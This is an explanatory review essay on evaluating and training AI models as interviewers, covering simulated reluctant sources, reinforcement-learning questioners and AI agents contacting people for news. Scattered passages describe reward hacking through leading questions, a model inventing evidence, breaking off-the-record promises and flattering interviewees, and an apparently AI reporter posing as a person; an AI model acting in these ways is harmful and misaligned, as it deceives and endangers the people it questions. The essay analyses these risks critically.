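| Who wrote the question | Nearly identical | Same information sought | Same motive | Same style | Same role in the conversation | Same fit to the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, plain prompt | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 36.2% | 53.0% |
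| Model, chain-of-thought | 4.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 12.8% | 37.0% | 56.9% |
| Model, outline | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 9.6% | 36.2% | 46.6% |
| Model, outline and chain-of-thought | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 29.9% | 43.1% |
| Former journalist | 8.2% | 17.5% | 35.4% | 40.2% | 54.5% | 60.3% |

Even the former journalist rarely wrote the same question as the original interviewer, and sought the same information only 17.5% of the time. An interview usually has several good next questions, so a mismatch doesn't make a question bad. Two reporters talking to the engineer might ask different things about the launch form while both trying to find out what happened to the last tests. But the former journalist's motive matched the original interviewer's about seven times as often as the model's did, so the model's questions often seem to have served a different purpose.

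The figures are rough, though, because the human row comes from one person and GPT-4o's judgements are slightly inconsistent. With chain-of-thought, it rated 4.5% of the model's questions as nearly identical to the original but only 3.6% as seeking the same information, which any nearly identical question must do. Adding an outline to the plain prompt lowered most of the scores, even though the outlines came from the interviewer's own questions and should have made matching easier. A list of topics evidently didn't help the model decide which one to raise next.

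Rating the quality of a model's questions would avoid the problem that many different questions can be good. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) does this by comparing the quality of GPT-4o's and trained interviewers' questions at the same point in an interview.

### Acknowledgements and follow-ups

Spangher and colleagues also classified each utterance by its role in the conversation. After studying 50 interviews, they defined eight roles, including follow-up questions, challenges and acknowledgement statements, and had Llama-3.1-70b label the utterances. About 9% of the human interviewers' utterances were acknowledgement statements, with the share rising from 5% early in an interview to more than 20% by the end. As interviewer, the model made almost none, whichever prompt it was given.

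In their introduction, the researchers give a much smaller gap, writing that models are 50% less likely to make acknowledgements. Half of 9% would be roughly one utterance in 22, but in their results they describe acknowledgements as "virtually absent". The detailed results are probably more reliable.

The model may have left out acknowledgements simply because the researchers asked it for a question. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of people using AI assistants and found almost the reverse. The assistants made too many acknowledgements and very few follow-ups. Users made nearly 16 times as many follow-ups as the assistants, which have less reason to ask for more because their job is to answer.

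Developers can also build acknowledgements into an AI interviewer. The one in *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) responds to people's answers with short statements such as "That's a valid concern about job displacement." But adding more acknowledgements won't necessarily help. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), people took stock expressions of empathy as evidence that the machine wasn't listening. Cox's remark to Mable John works because it refers directly to what she has just said.

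The model in the next-question test asked more follow-ups than the journalists did and returned less often to the main topics. As interviews went on, it increasingly asked for opinions or about the bigger picture. One of its questions was about "the changing dynamics of your neighborhood". At least three of the six examples the researchers print join two questions with "and", which lets a guest answer only the easier one.

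Spangher and colleagues see this as a failure to plan several turns ahead. The test is weak evidence about planning, because the model wrote one question at a time and never received an answer. The test would not have revealed a plan to raise the budget three questions later. Extra follow-ups might also help with a reluctant source. In the calls between police handlers and their informants, probing and paraphrasing were associated with more intelligence. A radio host with a few minutes of airtime has to move on sooner than a reporter who has half an hour with the engineer.

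### How the game works

A game that lasts for a whole interview is a better test of planning. To build one, the researchers used a model to summarise real interviews, listing the guest's answers as information items and the host's questions as objectives. An interview with Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, produced six items, including his view that interest rates would probably keep rising.

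The simulated source receives the items and one of the eight personas. The interviewer model receives the objectives and a fixed number of questions. Each turn goes like this:

1. The interviewer model reads the conversation so far and asks a question.
2. The simulated source picks out the items that would answer it, leaving aside any it has already released.
3. The simulated source rates from 1 to 5 how persuaded or comfortable it is, given its persona and the whole conversation.
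4. The program draws a random share, which tends to be larger when the rating is higher, and releases that share of the relevant items.
5. The simulated source writes an answer containing those items, in the manner of its persona.

The interviewer's score at the end is the share of all the items that the source has released.

The ratings follow a written scale. A source should give a 1 if nothing in the conversation has helped it trust the interviewer, and a 3 if the interviewer has repeatedly used phrases that make it comfortable. It should give a 5 only if the interviewer has acknowledged its feelings, identity and specific concerns.

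The random share comes from a *Beta distribution*, a standard way of drawing numbers between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). Raising α moves the draws towards 1, and raising β moves them towards 0. Each persona has five of these distributions, one for each rating. The researchers published graphs of them but didn't list the parameters, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

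Suppose the simulated source is the engineer, and the interviewer model asks what happened in the week before the launch. Ten of her items are relevant. At a rating of 1, the share she releases might come from a Beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 8, which has an average of 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. She then releases two items on average and, after rounding to whole items, between one and three about 80% of the time. At a rating of 5, with α = 8 and β = 2, she releases eight items on average and between seven and nine about 80% of the time.

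Under these rules, an interviewer can get more information by using a whole question to reassure the source. Suppose the interviewer has four questions, all about the same ten items. If the rating stays at 1, each question leaves on average 80% of the remaining items unreleased, so four questions bring out about 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. If the first question only reassures her and lifts the rating to 5, the other three bring out about 1 − 0.2³ = 99%.

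Persistence also works, because later questions can still draw out the items she holds back. Ten questions at a rating of 1 would bring out about 89% of them, though the real engineer would have hung up long before the tenth.

### Checking the simulated sources against people

The score depends heavily on the model's comfort ratings, so the researchers compared them with people's. In 72 trials, a person played the source, received the information items and, after each question, rated how persuaded they felt. The person's ratings and the model's correlated at .43. Excluding adversarial sources raised the correlation to .68.

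With a correlation of .43, the model's ratings account for less than a fifth of the variation in people's ratings, compared with nearly half at .68. Spangher and colleagues conclude that they can simulate persuadability "relatively well", which seems fair for seven of the personas but not for the adversarial one.

The rating scale may be part of the trouble. In the researchers' scheme, facts and persistence persuade adversarial sources, but only interviewers who acknowledge feelings can get the top ratings. A hostile official might talk because the reporter has produced a damning document. The official would then be persuaded but not comfortable, and it isn't clear what rating that should get.

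When GPT-4o was the interviewer, adversarial sources gave up the least information, yet they scored as easier to persuade. The researchers suggest that hostility may disrupt the model. But the ratings for these sources agreed least with people's. The researchers had also decided in advance how much each persona would release at each rating, so differences between personas partly reflect those decisions.

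The trials checked only the ratings. They didn't test whether people who feel more comfortable reveal more, or how much more. The amount that a simulated source shares at a given rating comes from distributions the researchers chose, though they write in their abstract that simulated sources "mimic human behavior in information sharing".

### What the scores show

Four models took turns as the interviewer, and GPT-4o played every source. Spangher and colleagues ran 200 interviews, then repeated them in two easier versions of the game. In one, the source's comfort had no effect on what it released. In the other, the source released every relevant item as soon as the interviewer asked.

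| Interviewer model | Full game | Comfort has no effect | Nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 49.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 47.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 42.4% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 42.6% | 45.5% | 80.1% |

When the researchers removed persuasion, the Llama models gained 5.9 and 2.9 points, while the GPT-4o models lost 0.6 and 1.8, although the researchers write that scores improved slightly for all models. They give no margins of error for these scores. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of up to about five points between two separate sets of 200 interviews could easily be due to chance. Removing withholding as well added between 27 and 37 points, which is far too much to be due to chance.

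Spangher and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are poorly suited to persuading sources. They may be right, but these scores can't settle the question. The comparison between the full game and the version in which sources' comfort has no effect is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the relevant items sources release in that version. If they always release about half, a very poor persuader would score lower in the full game and a very good one would score higher, so similar scores would suggest middling skill. If they release only a fifth, similar scores would suggest a poor persuader.

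Fixing the comfort rating at 1 in one version and at 5 in another would be more informative. The gap between the two scores would show the most that persuasion could add, and the score in the full game would show how much of that the model achieved.

The table does contain a hint that some models are more persuasive than others. In the full game, the two GPT-4o models beat the two Llama models by about seven points on average. When comfort had no effect, their lead shrank to less than two points. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the comfort ratings. Perhaps the GPT-4o models are better at putting sources at ease, or perhaps GPT-4o, which gave the ratings, prefers the way its own family of models talks. Having a model from another company play the sources would help separate these explanations.

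The prompt also told all four interviewers to identify the source's persona and gave them advice for each one. A model could do well by recognising the persona and following the advice, without working out how to persuade the source itself. Even with this help, the models gained little or nothing from persuasion. They may have misidentified the personas, ignored the advice, or used a reassuring phrase only once when the scale calls for repetition. The researchers could narrow this down by reporting how often each model identified the persona correctly.

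When sources held nothing back, GPT-4o missed about 16% of the items, presumably because it never asked about them. When sources withheld information, the share it missed rose by another 34 percentage points. Some of that increase may have been unavoidable, since even a comfortable source can withhold an item. GPT-4o could have obtained some of the other withheld items by returning to a topic after a partial answer.

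Partial answers are hard to recognize, because a source who releases three items out of ten can still give a reply that sounds complete.

Scores also rose more slowly as the interviews went on. The researchers think the models may have had difficulty adjusting their questions. Some slowing would happen with any interviewer, though, because fewer items are left to find. If a source shares a fifth of the remaining information in each answer, each answer reveals less new information than the one before.

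There is also no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 50.4%, because people played only the source. In a sense the original hosts scored 100%, since all the items come from what their guests told them, but those guests weren't following rules that made them hold things back.

### Willing guests and equal facts

People who agree to appear on national radio have usually decided to talk before the interview begins. Outright refusals can be rare even in political interviews. *PolERo* (2026), a study of political evasion in Romania, classed 63% of interview replies as clear and under 4% as clear non-replies. The remaining third were neither, so people who agree to an interview don't always answer candidly.

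In the game, simulated sources therefore conceal things that real guests told a national audience. An anxious version of Dudley, for example, might be afraid to reveal that the Federal Reserve's interest-rate projections are only forecasts. A simulated source also faces no consequences for talking, whereas participants in the gang experiment by Neequaye and colleagues could at least lose points towards a prize.

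That experiment also suggests a deeper problem with the random draw. People disclosed some kinds of information far more often than others, but in the game every relevant item has the same chance of being disclosed. The simulated engineer would therefore be as likely to name her manager as to give the launch date.

The score also treats all items as equally valuable. Spangher and colleagues suggest giving more weight to memorable quotes or to items that the original interview spent more time on. Time is a doubtful measure for a reluctant source, because the most important thing the engineer knows takes one sentence to say.

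The score also does not depend on whether a statement is true. The simulated sources answer from their lists of items and have no instructions to lie, so an interviewer gains nothing by checking what they say. Experienced reporters habitually ask how a source knows something, but here that would only use up questions.

Harm to the source doesn't lower the score either. In one sample reply, an anxious source explains why a project was late and then adds, "But that's off the record." The items in that reply would still count. A model could score well while breaking the promises that persuaded someone to talk. The researchers warn that others might use their work to get sensitive information out of people.

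### Later tests

Much stronger models have since replaced all four interviewers. No one appears to have published a repeat of the game with models from 2025 or 2026, so how well they would do is unknown. Researchers have continued to test models as interviewers, but mostly with people who are happy to talk. *SparkMe* (2026), for example, instructs its simulated interviewee to answer every question. *RPS* (2026) does deal with information that people may deliberately withhold, but it is about training a model to ask for it, and its examples come from legal work rather than journalism.

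The closest later study of a model as a journalist is about science reporting. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to help young researchers explain their papers to the public. They had models interview a simulated researcher about 500 papers and measured how many of the questions were for clarification, about the scientific background, or about the effects on society.

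Results from Alshomary and colleagues show that written advice can be an unreliable way to guide a model. They gave GPT-4o mini detailed instructions to ask about both the scientific background and the social effects. Compared with a one-line prompt, the instructions nearly doubled the share of its questions about social effects, from 21% to 41%, but cut the share about scientific background from 43% to 13%. A combined score for all three kinds of question fell from .35 to .25. Two small models they trained for the task scored .35 and .42. The advice about personas in the news game may have had similarly uneven effects.

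Nine doctoral students in computer science also tried one of the trained models. Each student talked for ten minutes with the model about one of their own papers, and for ten minutes with an ordinary AI assistant about another. Seven preferred the trained model for learning to communicate. The trained model asked the questions, while the students had to lead the conversation with the assistant, so they may have just liked being interviewed. None of them had a reason to keep their research secret.

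*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a more thorough study, compares simulated interviews with real ones. The researchers tested five AI interviewers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, with 450 people. The interviews were for research, not journalism, and covered weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work. The researchers then ran the same interviewers with simulated participants, who differed in traits such as memory, talkativeness and willingness to share sensitive information.

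The simulations predicted the real results well, with an average correlation of .86 between simulated and real studies across 12 measures. For the amount of relevant material that participants provided, which is the closest measure to disclosure, the correlation was .74, with a margin of error from .37 to .91. This is much better evidence than the 72 trials of the news game, because the comparison uses whole interviews with real people. But Ivey and colleagues left out hostile participants, whom they considered too complex to simulate for now.

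The simulations were especially good at predicting which interviewers would offer more support or encouragement to real people, with a correlation of 1.00 after rounding. Since all five interviewers ran on the same model, any differences between them must come from how their developers set them up. The lack of acknowledgements in the next-question test may likewise have been due more to the prompt than to a limit of the model.

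The interviewer that obtained the most relevant material asked specific questions about every topic on its list and asked for an example when an answer lacked detail. Another tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer. "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," one participant told it. In the news game, repeating questions could have raised its score.

People who preferred not to share sensitive information were especially uncomfortable with detailed questions about subjects such as discrimination. Simulated participants tended to say so, with remarks like "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer would then move on. Real people were less likely to tell the interviewer, and many instead pressed a button to report the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. The anxious persona in the news game also voices its doubts, which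 gives the interviewer model something to respond to, whereas the engineer might just start giving shorter answers.

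## Training a model to draw out withheld information

None of the interviewer models in the simulated news interview had been trained for it. Training an interviewer requires a source to practise on, a measure of the information the interviewer obtains, and a *policy* that can change. The policy is the rule the interviewer uses to choose its next move, based on the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards moves that obtain more information.

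This can take thousands of questions, and no reluctant source would sit through the early attempts, so researchers usually train with simulated sources.

### Choosing a line of questioning

In *RPS* (Reinforcement Prompt Selection), Wang, Lu and colleagues train an interviewer that plays a lawyer. The simulated source plays the lawyer's client, a criminal defendant who holds facts that are favourable, neutral and unfavourable to the defence. In one case, the defendant stops a driver outside a housing complex and punches him in the face. The driver's debt to the defendant is a favourable fact, the punch is unfavourable, and the time and place are neutral.

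The interviewer can choose among four strategies, each a set of written instructions with examples.

| Strategy | Purpose | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Let the client talk freely | "Could you describe in detail what happened on that day?" |
| Precise | Pin down one fact | "Was the contract signed on May 10, 2023?" |
| Corroborative | Check the account against other details | "Do you recall what you wore?" |
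| Confrontational | Point to a gap in the account | "Were there any physical actions that took place during that time?" |

Each round goes like this:

1. A small neural network reads the conversation and the facts obtained so far, and picks a strategy.
2. A language model follows that strategy to write one question.
3. The simulated client answers in at most 30 Chinese characters.
4. Another model extracts the facts from the answer, and the program works out the reward.

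Training takes 500 interviews of ten rounds each. Only the small network is trained, so training takes little compute. The network can learn when to stop exploring and start confronting, but the language model doesn't get better at phrasing questions.

The cases come from IELegal, a dataset the researchers built from Chinese criminal records. It has 1,000 cases from the records and 1,000 that a language model expanded with plausible details. Half of each group is for training and half for testing.

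### The reward

The reward for a round is the share of the remaining gap that the round closes. If *d* is the distance between what the interviewer knows and the full set of facts, then

reward = (*d* before − *d* after) / *d* before.

If the distance falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the next round lowers the distance to 0.45, the reward is 0.15/0.6, which is again 0.25. Without the division, the second reward would be only 0.15, and later rewards would keep shrinking, even though the last facts may be the ones the client most wants to hide.

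As a side effect, the division rewards an interviewer more for making the same progress over two rounds than in one. Going from 0.8 to 0.45 in a single round would earn 0.35/0.8 = 0.44, compared with 0.50 over two rounds. This probably matters little, because an interviewer that uses extra rounds has fewer left for everything else.

Wang and colleagues' measure of distance in the legal cases is a bigger problem. For each fact the interviewer has extracted, the program finds the most similar true fact and scores how similar the two sentences are, then averages the scores. This average measures whether the interviewer's facts are right, but not how many are missing. If the source were the engineer, an interviewer that learned only the launch date could get a perfect score.

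Under this formula, drawing out a new fact can give the interviewer a negative reward. Suppose the interviewer has two facts that each score 0.9, and the engineer then makes a vague admission about her manager that scores 0.6. The average drops to 0.8. If the distance is one minus the similarity, it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the reward is −1. A policy trained this way would get a higher reward by not asking about the manager.

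### How well it worked

By the last round, the trained interviewer was ahead of all four fixed strategies on both halves of IELegal. It also beat a model with no strategy and a model that wrote itself a new strategy every round. The model that wrote its own strategies did worse than the fixed strategies, which the researchers had based on books about legal interviewing. On the padded cases, the trained interviewer started behind the others and overtook them later. The researchers suggest that asking very specific questions early limits what can come up.

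The paper plots these results as curves without listing the scores, so it gives no exact figure for the lead. The curves have the same weakness as the distance measure, in that a higher curve means more accurate facts but not necessarily more of them.

The researchers do give figures for a toy version without language. The source's information is a set of numbers in three clusters, and the source favours the flattering cluster. The interviewer has to work out what all three look like. Its error is measured by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The trained policy kept its error at about 0.01, while the error under random questioning rose from 3.36 to 3.51. A learned policy can therefore correct for a source's bias in principle, but random questioning is a weak baseline.

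### Training without the answers

To compute the reward, the program needs a complete list of what the client is hiding. That list is available in a simulation, and the trained network doesn't need the reward to conduct an interview. But the network couldn't keep learning from interviews with the real engineer, because nobody has a list of what she knows.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains a model to ask questions that are answered from a pool of documents, using tasks for which the researchers already know the necessary evidence. The program goes back to one step in a recorded run, tries eight different questions there and follows each to the end. This is an efficient way to find the best question, but a conversation with a real engineer can't be returned to an earlier step after a question has caused offence.

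In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) trained models without the list. They collected 2,281 interviews between people, including oral histories, US Supreme Court arguments and some journalism. Their reward counts the names, places, dates and similar items that a source mentions for the first time. The models learn to imitate the human interviewers, with more weight on questions that led to more new items over the rest of the interview.

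This reward doesn't require hidden facts, but it measures importance crudely. "My manager cancelled the tests" contains no name, place or date, so the engineer's most important sentence would probably earn nothing, while a rambling answer about three conferences would score highly. In one oral history, a single answer earned 223 points because the source told a very long story. De Lima and Yang recognise that a model could learn to game the count, but consider the risk small in their study because all the training questions came from real interviews. That safeguard wouldn't apply to a model that trained by asking its own questions.

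The results look discouraging at first. Crowd workers read 100 excerpts and rated possible next questions on several five-point scales. The models trained with the reward averaged 3.45 for how well their questions probed, below the models that simply imitated people (3.57), the human interviewers (3.71), and untrained models with detailed instructions (4.17).

The raters may just have liked long, polished questions. In the journalistic interviews, one model's questions averaged 49 tokens before training with the reward and 17 after, compared with 20 for the human interviewers. Nobody answered the questions, so the ratings don't show which ones would have drawn out more information.

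### A client who answers when asked

The simulated client in *RPS* answers questions about favourable and neutral facts fully and truthfully. It may leave out an unfavourable fact when asked a general question, but it must answer honestly when asked directly about that fact. An interviewer using the confrontational strategy is told that clients behave this way.

The interviewer therefore mostly has to guess what to ask about. A simulated engineer with these rules would say yes if asked, "Did your manager cancel the last tests?" A real engineer might lie, say she'd rather not discuss it, or hang up, and she would now know what the reporter suspects. Because the rules largely prevent refusal, the interviewer has no reason to reassure the source, and none of the four strategies includes reassurance.

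The rules make more sense for a client talking to a lawyer, who is on the client's side, than for a source talking to a reporter, though even defendants lie to their lawyers.

The simulated client can't detect a bluff either. One sample confrontational question mentions surveillance footage and another quotes meeting notes, but the simulated lawyer has neither. A model that copied these examples could invent evidence without penalty. Inventing evidence is an accusatorial tactic used on real suspects, and psychologists have studied it in experiments on false confessions.

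### Questions the interviewer never asks

Interviewers also miss information that nobody is hiding. In *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed simulated customers who wanted a website built. Each customer left some wishes out of the first request, about six on average, and revealed them only when asked a relevant question.

The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of these wishes. GPT-5.2 found 13%, although it used nearly all of its 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8% and stopped after about six. No model found more than about 1% of the wishes about visual style. Newer models may do better, but these were among the strongest available at the start of 2026.

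When the researchers also let the models reason before each question, DeepSeek asked its useful questions earlier, but it stopped after about six turns instead of eleven, and its share fell to 19%. Deciding when to stop is a separate skill, and training in *RPS* can't teach it because every interview there has ten rounds. Jin and colleagues propose reinforcement learning that would reward interviewers for how much they find and how efficiently, and would let them choose when to stop.

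They also suggest giving the interviewer a structured list of topics to cover. That would probably be enough to draw out the customers' wishes about style, since they didn't mind talking about colours. Some failures to get information from a reluctant source may be just as easy to fix. For example, an interviewer that never asks about the tests can't tell whether the engineer would have talked about them.

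Jin and colleagues checked their simulated customer more carefully than most. They replayed 33 real interviews, with 555 interviewer turns, and compared what the simulated customer revealed with what the real person had revealed. Agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated customer revealed too much in 8% of cases and too little in 13%. But the program supplied whether each question was relevant to a hidden wish, which left the simulated customer much less to judge.

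### Simulated sources that bend or won't budge

*PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposite faults in simulated patients for mental health interviews. Some are "faithful but rigid", sticking to the facts but reacting the same way however the interviewer treats them. One gave identical answers to a neutral interviewer and a supportive one.

Other simulated patients are "adaptive but vulnerable". They respond to the interviewer's manner, but they also pick up new details during the interview. In the researchers' illustration, a patient has felt low for five months and has seen less of other people for six. The interviewer confuses the two and asks what has changed "during these six months of low mood". The patient accepts the six months and later uses it to explain how the illness began. Simulated patients can also make things up without any suggestion from the interviewer.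 One, whose profile said only that she kept checking her emergency contacts, claimed that she had someone stay on the phone until she got home.

To address this, the researchers keep the patient's facts in a read-only profile. The conversation can change how much the patient reveals and how guarded it sounds, but not the facts. A checker compares each answer with the profile before the interviewer sees it.

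The researchers tested this with 30 profiles in 25-turn interviews and had two language models grade the answers from 1 to 5. One judge gave the new system 3.7 for sticking to the profile and the best of four older systems 2.7, while the other gave them 2.3 and 1.4. When the researchers removed the protection for facts, the score fell from 3.6 to 1.6. No people took part. The judge that gave the higher scores was the same model that played the patients, so the lower scores are probably safer to rely on.

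Consistency was a poor sign of accuracy. The harsher judge gave one of the older systems a perfect 5 for consistency across the interview but a 1, the lowest possible score, for sticking to the profile. A researcher who checked the simulated source only for contradictions between its answers would have missed that its story wasn't in the profile.

### Learning the simulator's faults

A policy can score well by learning the quirks of the model it trains with. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulated user's habit of agreeing can lead a model to seek that user's approval instead of doing the task.

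Suppose the simulated engineer goes along with suggestions. The interviewer asks, "Your manager threatened you, didn't he?" and she says yes. If the reward counts new statements, her answer increases it, and the policy will learn to ask more leading questions. Comparing her answers with the true facts helps only partly, because a similarity score may be almost the same whether she says five months or six. A real engineer might be offended by the question, or agree just to get it over with.

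A rigid source would teach the opposite bad habit. If kindness never changes the source's answers, a round spent on an acknowledgement is wasted, and training will tend to eliminate such statements. Similarly, a source that never tires of a repeated question, like those in the news interview, gives the policy no incentive to move on. Simulated sources can be less patient. In Ivey and colleagues' research interviews, both simulated and real, repetitive questioning was the most common failure. One simulated participant replied, "I've already answered this like five times now, so no."

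Most simulated users are easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulated customer scored 76 out of 100 for resembling people, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

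The simulated customers also gave higher ratings than people did. This is a problem for any reward based on a simulated source's self-reported comfort, such as the one in the news interview.

The clearest evidence of what happens after training comes from writing assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary model told to play a user. Another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. They then tested the assistants with 283 people and with a third simulated user, trained on a separate set of real messages.

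| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the unfamiliar user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user, but people could hardly tell one of them from the untrained version. Testing that assistant only with its training partner would have shown a gain of 20 points.

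The simulated sources in *RPS* and the news interview are role-playing models of this kind. Suh and colleagues found that giving the role-playing user random personas, such as an impatient one, helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model to play the user made no clear difference. The eight personas in the news interview might therefore make training a little more robust, but they can't replace data from real sources. Suh and colleagues studied writing assistants rather than interviewers, and their participants wanted the help. The gap could well be wider for sources who would rather not talk, because role-playing models are so cooperative.

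A simulated user built for training can prepare agents better than a much stronger general model. In *MIMESIS* (2026), researchers trained a small model on human conversations and taught it 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users, though all nine were also language models.

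Researchers have tested some AI interviewers on people. *SparkMe*, for example, balances covering topics and finding new themes against keeping the interview short. Its developers tested it with 70 people from seven professions and reported better follow-up questions and more insight into each profession. But no one appears to have trained an AI interviewer to obtain withheld facts and then tested it on people with a reason to withhold them.

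Transcripts from the experiments on the Scharff technique could supply some of the missing data, because they would provide both human evasions and the list of facts needed for the reward. A simulated source trained on them might evade questions more like a person does, but it would be imitating people who were playing a role and had agreed to reveal something.

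## Whether people will talk to a machine interviewer

An interviewer model gets no information from a person who won't talk to it, however well it is trained. This problem doesn't show up with simulated sources, because they answer every message. Researchers need to know whether real people will agree to the interview, how much they will tell the machine, and whether what they say is true. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others.

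### Asking for an interview

In 2026, *AI agents*, language models that can act on their own, for example by sending emails, began applying for journalism jobs. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, reports that at least four applicants identified themselves as agents when the Media Copilot, a newsletter about AI in the media, advertised for a freelance writer. One, called Ash, wrote a guide that Pachal thought might be publishable after editing and a full fact-check.

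Another, called Winnie, offered to interview people for case studies. Its own status report listed 113 emails to 63 organisations, one reply (from Pachal) and no interviews.

Pachal's explanation is that recipients won't think a request is worth their time if the person behind the agent didn't think it was worth theirs. That is plausible, but spam filters may have caught many of the emails, and a company has little reason to help an unknown freelancer with a case study, human or not. Nobody sent the same emails under a human name for comparison. Bad luck may also have played a part, since even if 2% of organisations were willing to give an interview, the chance of getting none from 63 would be about 28%.

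A survey researcher could accept a 2% agreement rate and write to 20,000 people to get 400 interviews, but an investigative reporter needs particular people. Only four people knew about the cancelled payroll tests, so emailing more people wouldn't help. If each of the four had a 2% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would talk is about 8%.

Amanda Hoover of Business Insider got people to talk to an agent she had built with software from ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. She used it for live virtual interviews after telling people what it was and why she was using it. According to Pachal, they agreed because they knew her and because the experiment was about AI. The agent flattered people and skipped follow-up questions. In the next-question test by Spangher and colleagues, the model erred the other way and asked more follow-ups than the journalists did, so developers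 can probably adjust how often an agent asks them.

The reporter could copy Hoover by agreeing on terms with the engineer himself and then sending an agent to ask the questions. But an agent saves time mainly when there are hundreds of interviews to do, and he has only one. He could also lose the interview, because she agreed to talk to him after hearing how he would protect her.

News outlets that run on AI mostly avoid the problem by using material that is already public. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a Reuters Institute article, cites a database of about 30 such outlets. One of them, RuntimeWire, beat *Wired* by three hours in reporting OpenAI's account of how its agents had hacked another company. OpenAI gave that account at a conference that nobody from RuntimeWire attended. The outlet's founder, Ryan Merket, spotted the news in a transcript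 and gave it to the system, which published a story about six minutes later.

*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two other outlets that work in a similar way. Croatia's Moj Kraj draws on more than 2,000 sources to cover over 124 localities, and the Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona uses what its founder calls a "live AI reporter" to draft stories about town halls. These outlets can be fast and useful, but they can't get what the engineer knows from a transcript or news feed.

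### A reporter who probably didn't exist

An agent can also pretend to be a person. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who asked for a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin forwarded a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026) concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly a machine.

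Oddly, the email gave the article's full title in advance, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Johnston found no Michael Chen publicly connected with the site. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, rated the email as fully AI-generated. It gave the same rating to 69% of the site's 94 articles and rated another 28% as partly AI-generated. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a human reporter can also use AI to draft an email.

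The site's code is better evidence. Johnston found parts of the private editing system in the files the site sends to every visitor's browser. The system had a box for "Suggested questions for the AI interviewer to ask" and a section for reviewing interviews that an "agent" had submitted. The operators had therefore built a way for a machine to interview people, although the code doesn't show that this machine wrote to Calvin.

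At least one person gave an interview. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share" his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. Many other quotations on the site seem to have come from older web pages. Nobody outside the site knows how many people it contacted, so its success rate can't be compared with Winnie's.

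Fuller was commenting on skills-based hiring, a subject on which an expert has little to fear from a reporter. The engineer would have much more reason to check who was writing to her, and she could search for the reporter's earlier stories or phone the newspaper and ask for him. A false identity is probably less likely to fool people who have more to lose.

An AI reporter can still hurt people who do reply. An Acutus article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, for comments on his podcast about people burning down data centres. The article listed the clients of his video production firm and reported that the site had asked each one whether it would keep working with him. It added that one had "privately indicated" it no longer did. Johnston asks whether the AI reporter followed the rules on off-the-record comments. A client who had said this in confidence to a newspaper reporter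 could complain to an editor, but Acutus named none.

Johnston links the site to Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm in New Hampshire. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. The articles often favoured Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. One client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on US elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future.

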